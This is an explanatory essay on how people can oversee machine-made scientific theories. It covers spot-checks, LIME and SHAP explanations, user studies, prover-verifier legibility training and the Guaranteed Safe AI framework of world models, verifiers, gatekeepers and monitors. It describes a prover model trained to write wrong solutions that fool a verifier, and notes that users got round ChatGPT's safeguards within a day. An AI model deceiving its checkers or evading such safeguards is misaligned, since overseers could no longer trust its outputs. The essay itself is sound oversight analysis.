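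Spot-checks of human judgements work best for conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence, and worst for long chains of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could use Lean to check the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the empirical parts. This would suit a theory of how a drug affects the heart, for example, if researchers could separate the calculations from the evidence about patients.

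### Checking predictions instead of steps

People can also test a theory of nature without reading it, by comparing its predictions with what happens. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling steps. If a theory fails in a fraction p of cases, it passes all n random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% when p is more than about 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. One failure in the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

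Suppose a theory predicts that a drug will not cause liver failure, and in a trial of 3,000 patients nobody's liver fails. The true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If ten million people then took the drug, up to 10,000 could suffer liver failure without contradicting the trial. To lower that bound to one in a million, researchers would need a trial of three million patients with no liver failures.

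The bound also applies only to cases like those in the sample. If 1% of patients have a rare kidney disease, a random sample of 300 will include about three of them. Even if the prediction is right for all three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such patients is 63%. Researchers can lower that bound by recruiting 300 patients with the disease, but they first have to suspect that the disease affects how well the prediction works.

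People can spot-check the rules of an explicit theory even if it has a million of them and nobody can read them all. If a rule applies in only one case in 100,000, there is only about a 0.3% chance that any of 300 random test cases will involve it. But a person can pick that rule from the text and look for a case where it applies. If 300 randomly chosen rules all pass such a test, we can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the theory's rules are faulty, including rules that rarely apply. This method doesn't work on a network that only predicts, because it has no list of rules to choose from.

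No sample can include conditions that have not yet arisen. Testing the pendulum formula only on gentle swings does not show how large its error could be on wide ones. If a theory predicts what a sensor records rather than the harm the sensor is meant to detect, even a million tests with a working sensor would not reveal the difference.

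## What can questions and local explanations tell people about a theory too large to read?

People who can't read a whole theory can still ask questions about it. A doctor who hears that a new drug may disturb the heartbeat wants to know why it happens and whether it will happen to her patient, and she doesn't need every statement in a theory of the body.

Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to answer such questions with a summary of its reasons. A person or another AI system could then ask it to justify any of those reasons, and then to justify that answer too, much as scientists do when they review one another's work.

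### One path through a million reasons

Suppose each statement in an explanation rests on ten others, down to a depth of six. The explanation then has 1,111,111 statements, of which a million are end points, such as measurements and definitions. A doctor who picks one reason at each level and asks about it reaches an end point in six steps. Each reply lists ten reasons, so she reads sixty statements, which takes an hour at a minute each. Reading the whole explanation at that rate would take years.

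After that hour, she knows the ten main reasons for the answer and can follow one of them down to something she can check. If she distrusts the claim about how the drug binds to a protein, she can go straight to it, whereas random checking would probably miss it. But she has read only ten of the million end points and doesn't know what supports the other nine main reasons. If the answer depends on all ten reasons, a mistake in the support for any of them could overturn it.

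The unread part may be smaller than it looks, because different branches can use the same statements. If the million end points use only 10,000 different statements, each appears a hundred times on average. The doctor can check part of many branches by checking one statement that appears often.

Omissions are harder to deal with. If the drug is dangerous only for patients with kidney disease, and the system leaves this out of its reasons, she could keep asking "why?" and never find out. She could ask which facts about a patient would change the answer, but then she would have to trust the system to search thoroughly for exceptions.

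### Two explanations of the same rule

Researchers developed local explanations for systems that make predictions without a written theory, but people can use them on any system that predicts. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced one popular method, LIME, in 2016. It makes many slightly altered copies of a case and records the system's prediction f(z) for each copy z. It then fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, by making this total as small as possible:

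Σ w(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

The weight w(z) is larger for copies closer to the original case, so g describes how the system behaves near that case.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among its inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the inputs in the set S keep their actual values and the others vary. With two inputs, the first one's share is

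φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

With two inputs, SHAP calculates the first input's share by averaging what it adds to the prediction on its own and what it adds once the second is known. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every order in which they could be added. The shares always sum to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

Suppose a theory of farming includes the rule that a field yields 5 + xy tonnes per hectare, where x is the amount of fertiliser and y is the rainfall, both measured as differences from their usual levels. Extra fertiliser raises the yield in wet fields and lowers it in dry ones. The table shows the two methods applied to four equally common kinds of field.

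| Fertiliser (x) | Rainfall (y) | Yield | LIME: effect of one more unit of fertiliser | SHAP: shares of fertiliser and rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | +1 | +½, +½ |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | −½, −½ |
| −1 | 1 | 4 | +1 | −½, −½ |
| −1 | −1 | 6 | −1 | +½, +½ |

LIME fits the formula 4 + x + y to the field in the first row and 6 − x + y to the field in the second. Each formula is correct near its own field, but fertiliser raises the yield in the first formula and lowers it in the second. A farmer who applied the first formula to a dry field with two extra units of fertiliser would expect 5 tonnes, but the rule gives 3. SHAP produces the same shares for the first and last rows, although more fertiliser would raise the yield in one field and lower it in the other.

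Neither method gives the reader the rule. Someone who saw all four rows could probably guess it, but twenty inputs, each high or low, would produce about a million rows.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is general. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the functions that could have produced the prediction to a less complex set, meaning one whose members are less able to fit random noise. If the system could be any smooth function, its slope at one point reveals almost nothing about its behaviour elsewhere, so an explanation based on that slope is not informative. LIME approximates such an explanation. SHAP explanations are also uninformative if the system could be a decision tree of any depth.

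Local explanations become informative if the developer can also guarantee something about the system, for example that its decision trees are shallow or that an explanation holds throughout a stated region. Günther and colleagues conjecture that any function with useful local explanations everywhere must already be simple. If so, local explanations are least useful for complex systems, which are the ones people need explained.

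If the theory is explicit, a system can do better by quoting the rule itself. Someone who reads "5 + xy" can work out the yield of any field the rule covers, but they still need to know which fields it covers and whether another rule overrides it.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group received only the advice. Others could also explore explanations, including SHAP, on a dashboard or through a chatbot. When their first answer was right and the AI system was wrong, people who received only the advice kept their answer 57% of the time, compared with 29% for those with the dashboard and 11% for those with a chatbot based on GPT-4.

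Explanations also seemed to make people more likely to accept correct advice, though the increase was statistically significant only for a simpler chatbot with fixed menus. Average accuracy was between 62% and 67% in every group, with no significant differences. People would have done better by always following the AI system. The explanations seem to have mainly made the advice more persuasive, whether or not it was right. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group after registering their study plan, so the 11% figure is less certain than the others.

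Explanations can also raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a question and predicted its answer to a slightly different one. For example, the first question might ask whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. When participants could read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Explanations raised the accuracy of AI judges on the same kind of task by 15 to 30 percentage points on average, so here too AI judges were a poor substitute for human readers. Earlier research had found that such explanations do not always match the computation that produced the answer.

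The results of *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) are more encouraging. In this preliminary study, 42 people predicted bicycle rentals using a model deliberately trained on too little data, with graphs showing how each input affected its predictions. After practising on sixteen cases with the true figures, participants were off by 99 rentals on average in new cases, compared with 121 for the model. They were less good at identifying where the model went wrong, and chose the right range of values 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A chatbot helped no more than a fixed list of questions and answers. Every participant saw the graphs, so they may have outperformed the model because of the practice or common sense about when people cycle.

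Other research is mixed too. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a study in which explanations helped people judge whether a system's stock price predictions were correct, and another in which implausible explanations led people to underestimate an image classifier. In the meta-analysis *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025), people performed better with AI advice and explanations than without help, but the explanations were not the main reason, and the type of explanation made little difference.

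People can at least learn to get information from such systems. In 30 sessions with *SimXAI* (2026), a system for talking to a model about its predictions, users answered 84% of questions about explanations correctly, a higher share than with an older system. But noticing that a model is wrong is harder than finding out what it does, because it also requires knowledge of the subject.

Most participants in the loan and bicycle studies were not specialists, and they spent about an hour or less on a small model. A cardiologist who questioned a system for weeks might catch far more, but these experiments provide no evidence either way.

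### Training a system to write for a weaker reader

Developers can also train a system to give answers that people find easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first rewarded a language model only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

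The researchers then trained two models together. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. Sometimes the prover had to write a correct solution that the verifier would accept, and sometimes a wrong one that would fool it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People who had 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the prover's honest attempts, although the training had used no human judgements of readability.

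The prover lost some accuracy in return. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its score at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution for a small verifier while keeping the same answer. Training rewards the translator for making correct answers convincing and penalises it for making wrong ones convincing. In their experiment, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%. The translations generally became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee used small models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

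Kirchner and colleagues got good results when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. If people can't follow even a simplified argument, this kind of training may not help them.

Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, from an explanation of how the model reached it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that a text may be coherent from line to line and still skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. A reader who can ask questions can request the missing steps. But a school mathematics solution is short enough to read in full, so these experiments don't show whether the same training would make a theory with a million statements easier to explore.

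### Does anyone have to understand the whole?

Science already depends on people who each understand only part of it. More than 5,000 physicists signed the 2015 paper that combined two measurements of the Higgs boson's mass, and none of them could have explained every component of the detectors and every step of the analysis. Someone outside physics would need years of study to follow even one specialist's full explanation, so people consult experts, who in turn consult other experts.

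On this view, a theory with a million statements is manageable. If one specialist can master 2,000 statements, 500 specialists can cover the theory. Assigning five people to each part, so that they can check one another, would take 2,500 people, fewer than signed the Higgs paper.

Brian Conrad's objection to the Riemann proof, that its author did not fully understand it, sets a stricter standard, which much of modern physics would also fail. But the farming example shows why covering each part separately isn't enough. Suppose one specialist studies fertiliser and averages over rainfall, while another studies rainfall and averages over fertiliser. Across the four kinds of field, each finds an average yield of 5 tonnes whatever the level of their own input. Both would wrongly conclude that their input has no effect, so someone has to study the two inputs together.

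People have to understand the connections as well as the parts, though no one person has to know them all. A theory with 500 parts has 124,750 pairs of parts that could be connected. If each part depends directly on at most ten others, there are no more than 5,000 connections to study, and the specialists who study the parts could divide those up too. Dividing the work is much more promising if machine-made theories are sparse, as the designers of Scientist AI expect. If nearly everything affects everything else, a large team may understand every part and still be unable to explain why the theory gives a particular answer.

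Human experts also have knowledge of their own, acquired from different teachers, experiments and mistakes. The AI system that produced a new theory may at first be the only source of explanations for it. If all five specialists on one part learn it from that system, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They need a way to test what they have learned without asking the system, such as an experiment or an older theory that covers some of the same cases.

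## What does each outcome mean for human oversight?

Somebody has to approve a machine-made theory before anyone acts on it. Reviewers may be able to read the whole theory. If it is too long, they may read a short statement of it and rely on software to check the rest. If there is no theory that software can check, they can only test predictions.

### Two power lines and a safety proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose letting an AI system act only after a formal check of its safety. Yoshua Bengio is one of the co-authors. The check has three parts:

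- The world model describes mathematically what would happen as a result of the system's actions.
- The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose a neural network controls a city's electricity supply, which arrives through two lines that can each carry up to 100 megawatts. The network's design keeps each line's share of the load between 40% and 60%. In the world model, the city never needs more than 150 megawatts. The specification is that neither line may carry more than 100 megawatts. The proof is one line of arithmetic, since 60% of 150 is 90, and it doesn't require knowing how the network chooses the shares.

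Now suppose the engineers have made three mistakes. The world model leaves out heatwaves, when the city needs 180 megawatts and one line could carry 108. It also leaves out line failures, which shift the whole load to the other line. And the specification doesn't require the controller to supply any power, so a controller that blacked out the city would pass. The proof is still valid, because it shows only that the controller meets the specification in the world model.

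### When people can read the whole model

An engineer could read this world model in a minute. She would probably question the 150 megawatts if she remembered the last heatwave, and notice that the specification allows a blackout. It would be harder for her to spot that the model leaves out line failures, because nothing in the text is false and she has to know from elsewhere that lines fail. If nobody yet knows about a mechanism, reading the model won't reveal that it is missing.

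Readers also overlook errors in what they read. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's short, faulty proof of the four-color theorem for eleven years, and people who could see a formula for apartment prices were worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who could not. Even a readable theory therefore needs a machine to check its calculations.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. They expect this approach to give people the best understanding of a model's assumptions. But they doubt that anyone could write a sufficiently accurate model of the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem by hand.

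### When software checks everything but the statement

A national grid has thousands of power lines, and a machine's world model of it might run to a million lines of code. Engineers could still read the specification and see that it permits a blackout. But the proof would establish only that no power line is overloaded in any situation the model allows, and the model's limit on demand would be somewhere in the code.

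*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that covers formal methods, warns that such guarantees are only as reliable as the world model. If nobody can audit that model, people must trust whoever or whatever wrote it instead of trusting the controller. That may still be an improvement. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well, so a world model may be easier to inspect than the system it is used to check. Engineers can also reuse the world model for the next controller.

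The paper includes a formula for what remains uncertain. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the grid controller acts once a minute and ε is one in 100,000. The guaranteed probability of safety is then about 98.6% for a day but only about 0.5% for a year. These are lower limits, so the true probability could be much higher. But ε has to come from data or from people who understand the model, not from the proof.

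Dalrymple and colleagues say that people must be able to trust the world model, so it should ideally be understandable. They rank ways of building one by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can read ranks low. A network that generates causal models ranks higher, and they place an early version of Scientist AI at this level. People test the network by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already proposed. This test could reveal that the network gave too little weight to a known mechanism, but not that it left out one scientists have yet to discover. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher still, and models that software has verified against the laws of physics rank above those.

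They also concede that a model of human behaviour may not be both readable and highly accurate. They propose letting the people in the model do anything within a stated range and requiring the proof to cover every case.

Machine-written world models can pass automatic checks and still differ from what people intended. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to write formal models of nine simple games. Of 135 attempts, 134 passed checks such as whether the probabilities added up to one. Only 28 of those had exactly the same structure as the researchers' models, and the main difference was added structure. Some of these mismatches are probably harmless, because a model that divides one situation into two no longer matches even if its predictions stay the same. Claude Opus 5 matched the researchers'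 model once in 27 attempts, while the much older Llama 3.3 did so nine times, which also suggests that the comparison penalises detail as well as error. But the automatic checks couldn't distinguish harmless detail from an invented rule. The researchers had to supply a correct model for comparison, which nobody has for a national grid.

### Can a cautious model still be useful?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. In his example, engineers used a formal tool to show that the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software was free of certain internal faults. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

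Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, a model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the actual temperature is 20 or 40. Formal methods researchers call a model sound if everything that follows from it is true, even if it leaves much undecided.

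A sound model of the two power lines would include the possibility that either could fail at any moment. The controller could never send the city more than 100 megawatts, because one line might suddenly have to carry everything. If demand peaked at 150 megawatts, a third of it would go unmet. The engineers could avoid this by adding a third line, or by using a more detailed model to prove that they can cut demand before the remaining line overheats. A cautious model thus protects against the failures people thought to include, but it can make the system much less useful.

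Zac Hatfield-Dodds discussed the original paper at a workshop but doesn't accept its central claims. He doubts that models can be both sound and informative enough to use. Commenting on Ammann's post, he called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several projects had funding to test the idea.

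The disagreement is sharpest in biology. Dickson says predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body over years, whereas in 2022 researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann proposes checking only whether any protein from the virus could help it enter a human cell. She accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the biology such proposals require is far beyond current science. A specification narrow enough to prove may also leave out some of the harm people meant to prevent. Even if Ammann's check worked, it would not cover another danger Dickson mentions, in which someone inserts a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

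Steve Omohundro, another co-author, answered in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design systems to be easy to verify. A commenter replied that this works for what a program itself does but not for harm it might cause elsewhere. To rule out such harm, the specification would have to cover every way other systems can break, including faults nobody has discovered.

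Ammann's other safeguards apply after approval. A monitor compares the world with the model's predictions, and a simpler backup controller takes over if they differ. The main controller then only has to keep the grid in a state from which the backup can recover it, so the verifier only has to check a few steps ahead. In the example, the monitor would detect demand rising above 150 megawatts. It would detect a failed line only after the failure, and the backup might then have only seconds to act. Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitoring but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Ammann says the guarantee is conditional, in which case monitoring makes sense.

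### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. The programme began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027, according to its May 2026 plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*. The original aims were to show that AI could safely run systems such as energy networks, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

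In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop AI for writing and checking the models. ARIA (2025) explained that it expected ordinary frontier systems to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to software tools for formal modelling and proof. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

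ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Another call for proposals opened in September, and ARIA planned to notify the first applicants on 30 November.

There is good evidence that proofs help in cybersecurity. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carried people. A program's code is available in full, but how a grid behaves also depends on weather, ageing equipment and people, so success in cybersecurity would be only weak evidence that anyone can write an adequate world model for a grid. Ammann nevertheless lists energy among the later applications.

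Her plan also acknowledges that as software takes over the checking, the remaining human work becomes more important. Trust, she writes, "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must audit carefully. The programme is funding tools that show them unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

### When people can only test predictions

Suppose the grid company has no written world model, only a network that predicts the load on each line. Engineers could test the controller for 1,000 ordinary days. Even if no line is overloaded, they could be 95% confident only that the overload rate is below about one a year, and only for days like those in the test.

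A trial on the real grid has an advantage over a proof because the grid includes mechanisms nobody has thought of. If a line happens to fail during the trial, the engineers will see the load shift even if none of them expected it. They can also switch a line off deliberately, but they first have to suspect that it matters. A simulator is another world model, so it may also leave out line failures.

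The table shows how people might fare with each mistake, and with an error in the proof itself.

| Mistake | People read everything | People read the statement and software checks the rest | People only test predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand limit is too low | They notice if they know past demand | They notice only if the limit appears beside the statement | They notice if the trial includes a heatwave |
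| Model omits line failures | They notice if they think of failures | They probably miss it | They notice if a line fails during the trial |
| Specification permits a blackout | They probably notice | They probably notice | They notice if the controller causes one |
| Proof has an invalid step | They may miss it | The software rejects the proof | They have no proof to check |

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone can't show that a world model is safe to use, because errors can also enter through observations, planning or later updates. As a practical example, Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT before its release, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day.

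### Must people understand what they approve?

Bengio and colleagues make human understanding a core requirement of Scientist AI. Brian Conrad objected to the release of the Riemann proof because its author didn't fully understand it. In Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman calls a certificate an unsatisfying substitute for human scepticism.

Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, say that people need not understand the AI system or the proof, only the short program that checks the proof. Omohundro would let an untrusted system run any computation, provided a gatekeeper checks its proof before the system can affect the world. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* defends a similar division of labour in mathematics, partly because Lean's checker, unlike an AI model, follows fixed rules.

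Supporters of machine checks often point out that passengers board aircraft without understanding how they work. But Dalrymple and colleagues explain that developers in safety-critical industries must state the assumptions behind a safety assessment so that regulators can challenge them. The comparison therefore supports relying on software for the calculations, but not approving a world model that no expert can audit.

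They also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. With a deeper theory of engineering, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspections probably contributed too, but the theory let engineers calculate in advance how much load a new bridge could bear.

A machine check is enough for a theorem once experts have confirmed the formal statement, although the check may not cover the accompanying paper. Checking a grid controller also requires a world model, and the most dangerous mistakes may be things the model leaves out. Calculating the risk under the most pessimistic credible theory, as proposed for Scientist AI, helps only if one of the theories includes line failures.

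People who understand power grids can notice such an omission because they know things that aren't in the model. Machines may learn to do this too, and Ammann proposes using AI to look for gaps in specifications. If machines did this as reliably as experienced engineers, safety would be a weaker reason to insist on human understanding. People would still need some understanding to decide which risks are acceptable and to contest decisions.

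### Expertise when results arrive too fast

Friedman reports OpenAI's claim that its models took about three hours on average to reach each result in the October release, whereas two specialists had needed weeks to make just half of the Navier–Stokes argument readable. He is troubled that people treated the problems as solved on the day of release, before mathematicians could examine the solutions.

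He also describes how mathematicians acquire the judgement needed to do so. His teachers challenged his claims even when they knew them to be true, and he learned to look for weaknesses himself. He once described a problem to a famous mathematician, who identified in a single conversation the necessary assumptions that Friedman and his adviser had taken several months to find. Friedman attributes the mathematician's ability to years of forming mental pictures and then questioning them.

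A reviewer of the grid model also has to find unstated assumptions. If people approve results because the software accepts them, younger engineers and mathematicians may get too little practice at this, and the loss of skill might go unnoticed until an assumption fails. Friedman's story is one person's experience and doesn't measure any loss of skill. Machine results can also teach people. Four grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's moves, but they had time to study a few chosen positions.

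Ammann hopes that better tools will let a small team audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents. Such tools could save reviewers a lot of reading by showing them the most important assumptions. But an AI system would help choose what they see, and if it overlooked line failures when writing the world model, it might overlook them again when listing what the engineers should check.
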